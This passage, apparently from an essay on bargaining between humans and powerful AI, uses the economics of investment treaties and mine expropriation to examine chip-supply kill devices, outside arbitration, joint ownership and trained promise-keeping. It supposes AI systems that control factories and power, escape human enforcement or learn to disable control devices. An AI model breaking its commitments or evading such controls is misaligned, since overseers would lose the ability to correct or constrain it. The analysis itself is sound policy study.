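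This protects humans only until AI can rebuild the factories or has stockpiled enough chips. It would also make the human promise harder to believe, because people who can destroy the chip supply at will can use that power to demand better terms from an AI that has done nothing wrong. A device that responded only to an attack would be less threatening than a button in a president's office, but the AI would need a way to check how the device worked without learning how to disable it.

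### Arbitration and joint ownership

When investment treaties with outside arbitration work, it is because the host doesn't choose the judge and has something to lose outside its borders. An investor who wins can ask courts in other countries to seize some of the state's property there, and a state that refuses to pay may find it harder to attract new investors. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal think that a few poor countries that sign such treaties can push all the others into signing, because none wants to be the one investors avoid.

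Something similar could help humans while AI developers compete for chips and building sites. If one developer accepted binding outside supervision in return for better access, its rivals might have to accept it too. But these would be companies' promises, which human courts can already enforce.

It is harder to find an arbitrator for a promise made by AI itself. An AI today might see a human court as part of the host's government, since humans are one of the parties. Later, when humans are the ones who need protection, a human court could still rule on a dispute but might be unable to enforce its ruling against a stronger party. Mohseni concludes that laws that outlast human power would need either another AI to enforce them or a constraint inside the AI that made the promise. An AI enforcer could make other AIs keep their promises, but humans would have to trust it, since they would have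 no more power over it than over the others.

Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal reject joint ownership as a solution to this problem in mining, even though both sides would profit from the same business. The host could give a joint company the right to mine, wait until the foreign partner had paid for the mine, and then threaten to withdraw that right unless the host got more shares. If humans and AI systems owned an AI company jointly, the human stake would have the same weakness if AI controlled the sites and the power supply.

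The remaining option, which they describe with some distaste, is to make sure the host's government is friendly. Mining companies have backed politicians or bribed officials to do this, but a friendly minister could lose the next election. Humans have much more influence over the AI they may one day have to trust, because they train it. If training gave AI a lasting wish to keep its promises, humans wouldn't need an outside judge. But they would have to rely on that wish when the AI could break its promises unpunished, a situation that is very hard to test in advance.
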